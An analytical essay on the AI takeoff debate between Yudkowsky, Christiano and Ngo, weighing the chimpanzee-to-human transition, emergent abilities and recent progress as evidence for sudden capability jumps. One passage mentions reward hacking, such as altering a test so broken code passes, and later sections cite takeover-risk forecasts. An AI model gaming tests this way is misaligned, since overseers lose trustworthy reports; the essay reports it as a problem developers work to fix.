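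Ngo objected that many of the inventions behind civilization required much less intelligence than modern science does. People can improve a spear or a plough by tinkering, he said, but nobody would arrive at relativity that way. Yudkowsky replied that even steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. He seems to be wrong about the early ones, since Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how heat engines work. This history fits Ngo's picture rather well, because tinkerers built a useful machine that others then improved and eventually explained.

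Yudkowsky conceded one point to gradualism. After writing his 2013 report, he saw papers suggesting that human genes changed quickly over the last few thousand years, and he thought mental abilities might have changed too. If so, brains and culture were both improving during the period when culture seems to account for all the progress, and the timing of farming and science is weaker evidence for a purely cultural explanation.

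### When culture overtook natural selection

Even if culture came to matter far more than genetic change, it could have taken over gradually. In the September debate, Christiano said the obvious prediction was that cultural evolution would overtake genetic evolution when the two were equally fast. Suppose genes improve a lineage's abilities by 1 unit every thousand years, and culture at first adds 0.01. If culture's contribution doubles every thousand years, the combined rate is 1.64 after six doublings. After seven, it is 2.28, and culture contributes more than genes. The combined rate never doubles within a thousand years, although culture eventually accounts for nearly all the improvement.

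Yudkowsky asked exactly when in prehistory hominid intelligence had produced improvements as fast as evolution did. The question is fair, because the example assumes that genetic and cultural improvements can be measured in the same units, and nobody knows how to compare a slightly better memory with a slightly better spear.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an observer could have predicted. Christiano thought that culture was already changing unusually fast hundreds of thousands of years ago, and that by 20,000 years ago it was clear that something enormous was only tens of thousands of years away. Yudkowsky thought the same observer would have dismissed hominids because they could eat only as much as their niche offered and their handaxes were crude compared with biological structures such as a liver or a wasp's sting.

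Judging by the growth model, whether an observer would notice the acceleration depends on what they measure. After 100 generations, the community with 170 units still has little compared with what it will eventually accumulate. But each generation now adds 2.7 times as much as the first did, while in the community that will level off, each adds only about a third as much as its first did. Someone who tracked these additions would therefore notice the acceleration, although it is hard to see why anyone would have tracked them.

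### Pope's case that AI has already had its leap

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) uses culture to reject the comparison between human evolution and AI. People who fear a "sharp left turn" expect an AI's abilities to jump suddenly and its alignment not to keep up. They reason that natural selection built human brains, which then gained abilities much faster than selection could have supplied them. They think gradient descent might likewise build something inside an AI that learns much faster than gradient descent itself.

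Pope argues that human abilities leapt because humans became able to pass on much of what they learned, ending a large loss. A brain that learns something once a second takes nearly 800 million learning steps in 25 years, while its lineage's genes take one step per generation. When other animals died, almost everything they had learned was lost, and only a slight change in the mix of genes remained. AI systems trained on human text already benefit from what humans passed on, so Pope sees no reason to expect them to repeat the leap.

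The argument won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, but it understates how much other animals learn from each other. Young songbirds learn songs from older birds, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their mothers. Humans therefore improved on social learning that already existed. In the retention model, such an improvement could still have had a huge effect, so this objection doesn't refute Pope's explanation. But it does weaken the claim that a leap of this kind can happen only once, since retention can improve repeatedly, as it presumably did with writing and printing.

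Pope's title also claims too much. A leap can still be relevant to other cases after we explain why it happened. If we discarded every historical comparison whose mechanism is understood but doesn't apply directly to AI, we would also lose most of the comparisons that support gradual progress.

AI development still wastes learning in a similar way, to some extent. An AI system may work out a great deal during a long task, but most of that is lost when the task ends unless the system saves notes or its developers train on a record of the task.

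Yudkowsky had imagined such a threshold in his November log with Christiano, more than a year before Pope's essay. In his sketch of a fictional end of the world, a new training method looks like only a 20% improvement when Google researchers publish it. Another team adapts the method so that its AI can keep learning as it goes, which had not worked at all before, and the AI starts "running around accumulating knowledge". This closely resembles the change Pope describes in humans, except that Yudkowsky places it in AI's future.

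Christiano replies to such stories that the technology will be mediocre before it is great. He expects the mediocre version to be extremely valuable for speeding up research, so people should notice it and invest heavily before the great version arrives. An AI that retained a tenth of what it learned would presumably be worth building before one that retained nearly all of it. But in the table, most of the benefit of retention comes near the top of the range, so steady progress from 90% to 99.9% could still produce a very steep rise in accumulated knowledge.

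Human text may also not contain all the culture an AI needs. In his October exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that the real practice of science passes from mentor to student in rare lineages. He claimed that China gets little real science from its universities because it has few such lineages, which is hard to reconcile with China's strength in fields such as batteries and AI. But his narrower point about mentorship is plausible, because scientists never write down a good deal of what they learn by working beside other scientists.

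Inheriting knowledge is also different from adding to it. Yudkowsky argued that GPT-3 could rearrange sentences about economics but could not do science, and that it could not have invented a handaxe before anyone had seen one. In the model's terms, training on text had given GPT-3 a large stock S but no ability to add an amount a. AI systems have since made original discoveries in mathematics, so the limitation was temporary.

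### Copies that share what they learn

When Ngo raised culture in October 2021, Yudkowsky answered that AI would have advantages of its own. He said that human brains "don't scale and mesh", whereas developers could plausibly run more and more of an AI, which he called "communication between humans, but squared". Developers can also copy an entire trained network exactly, while a student spends years learning part of what a professor knows.

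In the growth model, faster generations would contribute much more to this advantage than perfect copying. With r at 98% and g at 3%, knowledge doubles about every 70 generations, or 1,740 years. Perfect retention alone would shorten that to 23 generations, or 590 years. If each generation also lasted six months, roughly the time between two versions of an AI system, the doubling time would fall to 12 years. These figures are not a forecast, because an AI's value of g could be very different from a human community's.

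Many copies of an AI help less if they all know the same things and make the same mistakes. If 1,000 copies spend a week on different problems, what each one learns doesn't automatically reach the others. They can write notes for one another, which is ordinary culture at high speed, or developers can train a new version on all of their experience. Only this pooled training comes close to linking brains directly, and it takes time and computing power.

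Ngo's more practical objection was that it was hard to make a neural network more capable by giving it more computing power after training. Yudkowsky replied that this weakness would lead people to invent better designs. He was right about the direction of progress, since developers now get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by having many instances work together.

Ngo also suggested that culture was such a sharp threshold for humans because our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from, and that they would have developed more gradually if they had. AI can learn from humans, whose text supplies much of what a system needs to know, so culture gives little reason to expect a leap before AI reaches the human level. Beyond that level, AI would have no older civilization to copy. If it could also add to knowledge faster than people and keep nearly all of what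 it learned, it would be in a position much more like that of early humans, and Pope's argument would no longer be a reason to expect slow progress.

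## Whether AI developers optimize for what matters

Christiano's reply also depends on AI developers aiming at the abilities that matter and making easy improvements soon after they become available. Unless they do both, AI progress will not be smoother than the chimpanzee-to-human transition, even if natural selection did not favor technical skill in apes. Developers who aimed at something else, or who left good ideas unused for a decade, could build up the same kind of overhang as the apes in the toy model.

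### What training rewards

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Developers have it assign probabilities to the next word of a passage, then adjust its internal numbers to make the actual word more probable. This training aims to reduce the loss, which is the average penalty for bad predictions. People pay for help with subjects like programming or law, and hardly ever for text prediction itself. The model learns about these subjects because that knowledge makes text about them easier to predict. Later stages of training reward answers that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as code that passes its tests. These targets are closer to usefulness, but they are still proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developers want.

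In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo objects to Christiano that developers may know what they want and still be unable to specify it to the training process, because good feedback is hard to provide or the right training environment is hard to build. He calls this problem capabilities misspecification. Developers might then reach AGI by training on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hoping that the skills generalize, as he says happened with GPT-3. In that case, aiming for useful AI would not help much, and scientific ability could arise in a model as a by-product, as it did in humans.

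Yudkowsky did not make this argument in his 2021 conversations with Christiano, and some of his remarks conflict with it. He said he had never expected AGI to be a side effect, because it is probably easier to build on purpose than by accident. He also named GPT-3 and MuZero as attempts to optimize for generality. He came closest when he said that the decisive technology might at first do little better on existing tasks but generalize to some less popular tasks, where it would improve much faster with scale. Standard benchmarks would not show such a system's advantage for a while.

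Scoring well on a training target doesn't always make an AI system useful. AI systems sometimes find reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task, such as altering a test so that broken code passes. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano says that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Reward hacks are a worry for anyone trying to control AI, but the repairs show that developers notice gaps between the proxy they train on and their goal, and work to close them. Natural selection never makes such repairs, because it has no goal beyond the proxy.

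### Selection by the whole field

Christiano anticipated part of Ngo's objection in the 2018 passage that Ngo quotes. He grants that a shift from "not caring about X" to caring about it often happens during training by gradient descent, but says it does not happen at the level of the machine-learning community.

Suppose a lab trains ten small models to predict text, and three of them turn out to write better code than the rest. The lab uses the methods behind those three for its next large model, and competitors copy the methods once they find out about them. A year later the typical model writes better code, although gradient descent optimized only for text prediction. Developers selected for coding ability between training runs, when they decided which methods to keep and fund.

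This outer selection is much coarser than gradient descent. If each large model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, an ability that develops anywhere in that tenfold range can look abrupt to customers. Labs can reduce the surprise by testing small models first and checking the large one during training, but only for abilities they think to test.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defends Christiano in the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that what a process selects for matters much more than how clever the process is. Even if people were as bad at optimizing as evolution, he would expect a continuous takeoff as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness. He imagines himself studying physics for years, then needing abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity and picking it up quickly. His algebra would improve suddenly while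 his physics improved steadily. It would be odd to call the late start an oversight, since he had not been trying to learn algebra before then.

Ngo answers that people can look in the wrong direction for a long time, and an overhang builds up while they do. His example is the field's dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Researchers wanted useful AI throughout that period but still neglected the method that turned out to be most productive. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. That standard is very demanding, though, and Christiano can allow for many missed improvements, provided that few of the big ones stay hidden once a lot of money depends on finding them.

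In a variant of his thought experiment about breeding chimpanzees, Ngo imagines breeders who choose, in each generation, the monkeys that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilization. Shah expects these monkeys to advance much more continuously than our ancestors did, at least if the breeders can reward early signs of intelligence or culture. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking their progress would be about as abrupt as ours. Shah's condition also applies to AI developers, who can't select for an ability until they see some early sign of it.

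Yudkowsky's objection resembles Ngo's point about neglect. He says Christiano's view requires the path to AGI to contain no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for things that people could know but few do. He thinks technical advances very often come from areas where so few people were investing that their efforts didn't overlap. For instance, the Wright brothers' spending on their first aeroplane was a tiny part of what the world was spending on better ways to travel.

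On 4 November 2021 he asked whether Christiano's view depended on the decisive research being mainstream. Christiano said that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected more work to go into whatever led to transformative AI than was going into language models in 2021, when he thought the field was three to four orders of magnitude smaller than semiconductors. The prediction was risky but looks right so far, since the strongest systems of 2026 descend from those language models and companies now spend far more on them.

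Yudkowsky and Christiano had just been arguing over a test case, EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, or about two hours. Yudkowsky thought at first that this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI. The writer Gwern then estimated that EfficientZero was about four times as efficient as the comparable earlier method. Christiano guessed that efficiency had risen about fourfold and twofold in the two previous years, so he found another fourfold gain unremarkable. He also expects jumps mainly in neglected areas, and few people had been working on learning from so little play. DeepMind soon published similar results, and Yudkowsky conceded the point.

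Yudkowsky also made the fair complaint that if jumps on unprofitable benchmarks do not count against Christiano, smooth progress on them should not support his view either. Much of the evidence available in 2021 came from such benchmarks.

### Smooth losses and sudden skills

A language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers increase its size, data and computing power, but its performance on particular tasks may not improve so evenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many tasks on which smaller models did about as well as chance and larger ones did far better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Christiano describes the same pattern in evolution, with steady progress on the rewarded quantity and leaps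 in other abilities.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the leaps come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose an answer is 20 symbols long and earns credit only if every symbol is right. A model that gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰.

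| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who looked only at the second column would see an ability appear from almost nothing. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they scored the same models' answers on a more gradual scale, the improvement usually looked smooth.

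Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a third explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained many copies of small models from different random starting points. On some tasks, a copy tended either to learn the skill or to fail badly, and the odds of success changed continuously as the models grew. Someone who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden leap in performance. This resembles Christiano's distinction between a single training run and the whole field, since the average over many runs can be smooth even when individual runs are not.

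The scoring explanation is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests, because plenty of real work is all-or-nothing. A program with 20 essential steps may be worthless if one of them is wrong. Yudkowsky made a similar point in September 2021, when he compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". If customers pay only for complete answers, usefulness follows the second column of the table, and developers who aim directly for usefulness would also see a leap.

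Christiano's view still holds in cases where a person can find and fix the AI's mistakes. A programmer may gladly pay for a system that gets nine out of ten steps right, long before anyone would let it work alone. A passenger in a self-driving car has much less opportunity to correct an error. How smoothly an AI becomes more useful may therefore depend as much on the job as on the AI.

### How often technologies jump

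*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases Google DeepMind's safety plan partly on an assumption called approximate continuity, which is that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. Shah and colleagues think they would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. AI progress does not appear to them to be that discontinuous, so they can test their methods on each generation of models before the next.

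The history of other technologies gives some support to this assumption. In 2020 AI Impacts reported that it had examined about three dozen technological trends and found ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Such jumps are presumably much rarer for a typical technology in a typical decade, because AI Impacts looked for likely cases and many of the trends cover a century or more.

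Christiano considers nuclear weapons the outer limit of what is plausible for AI. He first said that they came from a country that was practically outspending the rest of the world on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that America made up only about 35% of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project a couple of percent. On those figures, a huge jump in explosive power came from a small part of a very well-funded field, which seems to support Yudkowsky. Christiano's better point is that the first bombs were expensive. He thought it took a few more years and tens of billions more dollars before nuclear weapons significantly improved destruction per dollar.

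Computer Go is an example from within AI. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength. DeepMind's strongest Go program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, or 16 years of progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that exaggerate the differences between top programs, he guessed that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend. He attributed the jump to the lack of earlier investment, since individual programmers had held the records before a large lab entered the field.

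More people were working on language modelling. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is one of the most celebrated recent ideas in AI, but Christiano estimated that the design it replaced, with continued refinement, was behind by only about a factor of three. These two cases fit his claim that jumps become smaller as more people work on a problem, but they are too few to establish it.

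Ngo doubts that the record of other technologies applies to AI, because the price of computing power has been falling exponentially. Cheap computing might make progress smoother or more abrupt, depending on how it combines with new ideas. Suppose an idea adds 20 units of ability. It triples the ability of a system that scores 10, but adds only 10% to that of a system that has reached 200 through computing power alone. If the idea instead triples a system's ability, it adds 20 units to the first system and 400 to the second. The longer people overlook an idea that multiplies ability while computing power grows, the larger the jump when they find it.

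Ngo's best guess is that AI used to be in the first situation and has been moving towards the second, as researchers rely less on specialist knowledge and more on methods that exploit computing power. He would rather compare AI with fields that depend directly on another resource whose price is falling fast, such as DNA sequencing. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the AI Impacts figures, though it does not provide a better number.

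### What has happened since 2021

In September 2021 Cotra proposed that Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students. Yudkowsky was reluctant, saying he would not necessarily predict a break in a trend that already had two years of data. At the time, the best models solved about 7% of the problems. Forecasters in a contest run that summer by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50%.

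The two men did later record a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for giving the higher probability. The result is evidence that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that one change in design caused a leap.

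Programming tools provide a test closer to usefulness. Christiano suggested in 2021 that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would grow to produce less than $10 million a year in value and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation, or by a massive leap within two years and adoption by many programmers. If the value had reached $10 million in 2022, annual doubling would have taken it to $80 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release.

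Christiano was right that a long series of mediocre programming assistants that people found valuable would come before the very good ones. He badly underestimated how steeply the assistants' value would rise. Yudkowsky's prediction was so broad that it is hard to give him much credit for the outcome.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured progress more directly. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before an AI system fails at it half the time. In 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. AI would go from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in 21 months if the length doubled every seven months, or in a year if it doubled every four.

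This steady doubling does not require any dramatic change in the AI system. If a system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of h per hour of work, its chance of finishing a task of T hours is e^(−hT), which equals one half when T is (ln 2)/h. Halving the mistake rate therefore doubles the length of task the system can finish half the time. What people use AI for could still change abruptly while the trend stays steady, because a system that can work unsupervised for a day suits jobs that nobody would give to one that can work for a minute.

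According to Patel, METR reported in November 2026, after an investigation inside Anthropic, that AI progress had doubled in speed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) surveys the reaction in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its estimates of when AI will be able to take over AI research. He agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people are overreacting. He also suspects that many forecasters were belatedly accepting things that Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months, and asks whether the exact points on one graph really affect their views that much. He notes that small differences in acceleration can greatly change when something happens.

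A doubling in speed is a large change, but it is a change in slope, gradual enough for METR to measure as it happened. That fits Christiano's expectations better than a scenario in which AI contributes almost nothing to research until it suddenly takes over.

Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. If revenue measures usefulness, ability and usefulness have started to diverge, as Yudkowsky expected. But revenue may be a poor measure because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021, competing companies may earn much less than the value they produce.

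### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen, told Patel there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He meant systems that would be much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

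Christiano's reason for expecting rapid progress has little to do with apes, so this is less of a concession to Yudkowsky than it sounds. His main short-term worry is that AI companies are increasingly automating AI development, which could rapidly raise both the quality and the quantity of research labour. He described the same process in September 2021, when he said that AI's output might double once a year for several years and then, once AI had taken over the research, in six months and then in three. Apart from the timing, Mowshowitz finds the new forecast remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016.

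Suppose that every doubling of research effort adds one unit of ability, and that successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. Six doublings then take just under two years, and the last three take less than three months. Ability rises in a straight line when plotted against doublings of research effort, but the line becomes almost vertical when plotted against calendar time. In their safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume only that progress is continuous with respect to inputs. They place no limit on its speed in calendar time, because they find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop.

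A jump like the one Yudkowsky sees in human evolution would show up on both graphs. A small change in design would produce a large gain in ability, even if humans did all the research at a constant pace. Neither very rapid progress in 2027 nor a slow decade would therefore show whether he had read human evolution correctly. Telling the two mechanisms apart would require comparing gains in ability with the effort that produced them, and outsiders seldom see how much effort an AI company puts into a particular improvement.

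Both men also expected feedback from automated research eventually, but they disagreed about what would come before it. Christiano predicted that AI would automate AI research gradually. When he mentioned AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. The partial automation of 2026 matches Christiano's prediction, though Yudkowsky never ruled it out.

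Christiano has come closer to Yudkowsky's premises on another point. According to Patel, Christiano explains in the interview why a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave humans very little chance of competing with it. Such a system would have learned from artificial tasks and then applied its skills to a world it had never trained in. Yudkowsky draws much the same lesson from human brains. If it holds for AI, proxies may be enough to produce very general abilities, and developers may have trouble predicting which ones.

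Christiano's economic test for a slow takeoff also looks less likely to be met. World output is still growing at roughly 3% a year, far below the rate needed to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would count as fast by his 2018 definition, however smoothly ability had risen with research effort. In 2021 he also thought it very likely that the world would see a year of 10% growth before any catastrophe. He had never ruled out a fast takeoff, so the new forecast does not contradict the old one. But under the new forecast, there is a serious possibility that AI will transform AI research before it transforms the rest of the economy, as Yudkowsky had expected.

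## How much evidential weight the disanalogy removes

We can't tell from AI's record since 2021 whether Yudkowsky read human evolution correctly, so we have to weigh the comparison with apes by itself. Christiano replies that AI development is disanalogous to human evolution because AI developers are aiming at technical ability and natural selection wasn't. How much this difference weakens the evidence depends on how well it explains the human leap, and on which of Yudkowsky's claims the leap is supposed to support.

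### Evidence against a claim and reasons to doubt the evidence

Suppose a thermometer gives a child's temperature as 39°C. A second thermometer reading of 37°C would be evidence that the child has no fever. If the parents instead learn that the child has just drunk hot tea, they have a reason to ignore the 39°C reading, but no reason to think the child is well. If they already suspected a fever, they should go on suspecting it. The philosopher John Pollock called evidence like the second reading a rebutting defeater, and information like the tea an undercutting defeater.

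Christiano's reply weakens the chimpanzee-to-human transition as evidence for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If natural selection had left easy improvements to ape brains unused, our ancestors' abilities could have jumped whether or not AI's will. But the reply doesn't make smooth AI progress any more likely than it seemed before we considered the transition. Someone who was 90% confident of a jump in AI for other reasons could accept the whole reply and remain 90% confident.

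In Yudkowsky and Christiano's September log, Yudkowsky complains of "an argument from ignorance" and imagines a mirror-image essay that treats fast takeoff as the default and shows that each argument for slow takeoff might fail. He is right that this method works equally well in either direction. But Christiano also argues positively for smoothness, on the grounds that people who work hard to improve something usually improve it gradually. That argument belongs in the prior, the probability we give to a jump before considering apes, so it would be a mistake to count it again when we consider them.

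Yudkowsky can hardly object to undercutting arguments in general, because in his November conversation with Christiano he dismisses human kindness as evidence about AI in much the same way.

Christiano sometimes suggests that the human case fits his own view, which goes further than undercutting it as evidence for Yudkowsky's. In another exchange, Yudkowsky says we know roughly that, above some level, things go "whooosh humans-from-hominids style". Christiano answers that hominids seem to fit his claim that a new process of improvement takes over when it is about as fast as the old one. If he is right, the human case may not favour Yudkowsky at all.

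### The update in numbers

Let J be the claim that AI capability will jump even when developers aim at it, and let E be the human case, in which a modest change to an ape led to an enormous gain in ability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of J after taking E into account is

P(J | E) = P(E | J) × P(J) / [P(E | J) × P(J) + P(E | not J) × P(not J)].

The numbers that follow are illustrative, starting with a prior of 30% for J. This happens to be close to the one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Christiano, but his figure is about economic growth and presumably already reflects the evidence from apes.

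Suppose the human case had a probability of 0.8 if J is true and only 0.1 if J is false. The probability of J then rises from 30% to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. Now suppose the human case had a probability of 0.6 even if J is false, because natural selection did not select for technology. The probability of J then rises only to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.42), or about 36%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if J is true than if J is false, has fallen from 8 to 1.33.

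This slightly overstates the effect of the reply. Even if J is true, evolution might not have been selecting for technology, so the human case could arise in two ways under J. If they are independent, the human case has a probability of 1 − (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.92 under J, and the probability of J rises to about 40%.

Christiano's 2018 essay makes the point more generally, saying that the prior probability of his story "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence". Let p be the probability that his explanation alone produces the human case when J is false. Then P(E | not J) is at least p and P(E | J) is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/p. If p = 0.5, the evidence can at most double the odds on J, raising its probability from 30% to about 46%, even if Yudkowsky's theory predicts humans perfectly.

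| p | Largest possible likelihood ratio | Ceiling for J from a 30% prior | Ceiling for J from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 46% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 68% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 81% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 90% | 69% |

The limit weakens as p, the chance that Christiano's explanation would produce the human case, gets smaller. If p were 5%, the limit would hardly constrain Yudkowsky's argument.

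### How large p might be

Christiano's explanation works only if selection gave little reward to technical ability for a long time, and this neglect led to a leap like ours once the rewards changed. If the first condition has a 70% chance of being true, and the second has a 70% chance given the first, p is 0.49. If the first still has a 70% chance but such neglect leads to a leap like ours only one time in ten, p is 0.07.

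The long history of stone tools lowers p because it suggests that technical skill was rewarded early. If natural selection rarely leaves large available improvements unused, p would also be small. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo wishes for more examples of important leaps that were plausibly available long before they evolved, and suggests that multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record, may qualify. If they do, large leaps are a fairly normal result of natural selection, and explaining the human one requires no special theory of intelligence.

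Yudkowsky has a more general reason to keep p low. He says theories that "excuse away the few contradictory datapoints we have" often don't have very high priors. This is a good warning about hindsight, since anyone can think of a reason an inconvenient case doesn't count. Christiano's explanation is less vulnerable than most because he applies the same principle to ordinary technology. But p should still be the probability we would have given the explanation before learning that humans had leapt ahead.

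For that reason, Ngo's estimates can't be used directly. His 45% for weak selection would put the ceiling for J at 49%, but he made that estimate knowing that other species lack advanced culture, and he was judging which explanation matters most. He called Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing", and made only a small update towards very fast takeoff while writing his critique.

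Adding detail to E doesn't automatically help either side, because only the ratio between p and P(E | J) matters, and the detail can lower both. The late arrival of farming and science is awkward for Christiano, so adding it to E lowers p. But Yudkowsky's theory doesn't predict that people with modern brains would spend tens of thousands of years without farms either, so P(E | J) falls too.

A value of p from 0.3 to 0.7 seems defensible. The ceiling on the probability of J is then between 59% and 38%, so the human case should still raise the estimate of someone who starts at 30%, but to well below the 77% in the original calculation. The human case would be no evidence for J only if it were exactly as probable without J as with it. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution, but even a good explanation of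 this kind removes all of the evidence only if we are practically certain that it is correct and complete.

### Several weak pieces of evidence

Near the end of his essay, Christiano goes too far in saying that the arguments for fast takeoff are each "perfectly consistent" with continuous change, and so don't undermine it at all. Evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses and still favour one of them, as it does when its probability is 0.8 under one and 0.6 under the other, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. Yudkowsky lists four other examples of abrupt progress: fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins). If these four and the chimpanzee-to-human transition were independent and each had that ratio, together they would raise J from 30% to 64%.

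However, Yudkowsky chose those examples because they were abrupt. In the November conversation, while discussing EfficientZero, the Atari program, Christiano objected that citing isolated events "can't win that much" when he himself gave them perhaps a 10% chance. To gain more credit from them, Yudkowsky would have to give them a higher probability, and he would then lose credit whenever nothing unusual happened. Suppose that Yudkowsky's view gives each technology a 20% chance of jumping and Christiano's gives it 10%. One jump doubles the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, but six technologies that don't jump almost exactly cancel that gain.

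### What happens to each of Yudkowsky's claims

J is the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, and the reply affects the earlier steps differently. It leaves intact the claim that a small change had a huge effect. Christiano relies on that claim, because his account requires simple changes that selection had passed over. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* sees the real question as whether we should expect people to miss similar changes in AI.

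The disanalogy weakens the claim about marginal returns more than it may seem to. Yudkowsky inferred from the growth of hominin brains that further improvements had remained worthwhile. But suppose each improvement added half as much ability as the one before, while changes in the hominin way of life doubled the value of a unit of ability each time. Every improvement would then raise fitness by the same amount and spread equally fast. Returns would look steady in the fossil record even though the gains in ability were halving.

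If hominins had a stock of neglected improvements to draw on, their early gains would also have been unusually large and a poor guide to normal returns. If AI developers use improvements as they become available, they should expect less from each extra hour of work than hominins got from each extra mutation. González-Forero's models still give Yudkowsky some independent support, but the fossil evidence alone constrains returns in ability less tightly than returns in fitness.

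The disanalogy barely weakens the evidence for generality. Humans build nuclear power plants, so minds that generalize this widely are possible. Under the rival hypothesis that no such mind can exist, the human case has a probability of zero, so there is no p to limit the update. Yudkowsky has good grounds for saying that we can learn "something about underlying mechanics" from the case even if evolution wasn't selecting for this ability. If anything, the generalization is more impressive if selection did little to favor scientific ability.

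That still leaves open how generality arrives. According to Shah's summary in Shulman and Yudkowsky's log, Yudkowsky thinks a single underlying driver of impact on the world went from absent to fully present between chimpanzees and humans, while Christiano thinks there are only increasingly general heuristics, whose effects came unusually fast in evolution because the more general ones hadn't been very useful. Both accounts end with a general human mind, so the existence of one isn't evidence for either over the other.

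The reply mainly weakens the claim that AI may therefore jump, but it addresses only one route to a jump. J covers jumps that happen even though developers are aiming at the right thing, but developers could also aim badly or overlook a good idea for years. If J has a probability of 36%, and there is a 20% chance of a jump through neglect when J is false, the total chance of a jump is 0.36 + (0.64 × 0.2), or about 49%. The better Christiano's explanation of neglect accounts for what happened to apes, the more we should worry about neglect in AI.

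Ngo doubts that people would have predicted huge gains from cultural learning in chimpanzees before seeing any examples of it. AI researchers have humans as an example to learn from, but Ngo adds that they have made little progress in understanding how human intelligence works.

Cotra raised a different difficulty, which doesn't depend on what selection was rewarding. Yudkowsky placed evolution's main innovation long before apes, so Cotra asked why the matching event in AI couldn't be the invention of neural networks in the 1960s or of backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust a network's connections) in the 1980s. If it was, the human case gives no reason to expect another such innovation. Its lesson for AI would be about the effects of scale, which developers can study as they go. Someone could therefore accept Yudkowsky's account of the biology and still reject J.

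### One lineage, and the one we belong to

We know of only one species that has built a technological civilization. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, admits to "inductions from a sample size of one" but still uses natural evolution as a guide. That can be reasonable, since one observation can have a large likelihood ratio. The greater problem is that only a species that had made the leap could ask the question, so we were bound to find a leap in our own ancestry.

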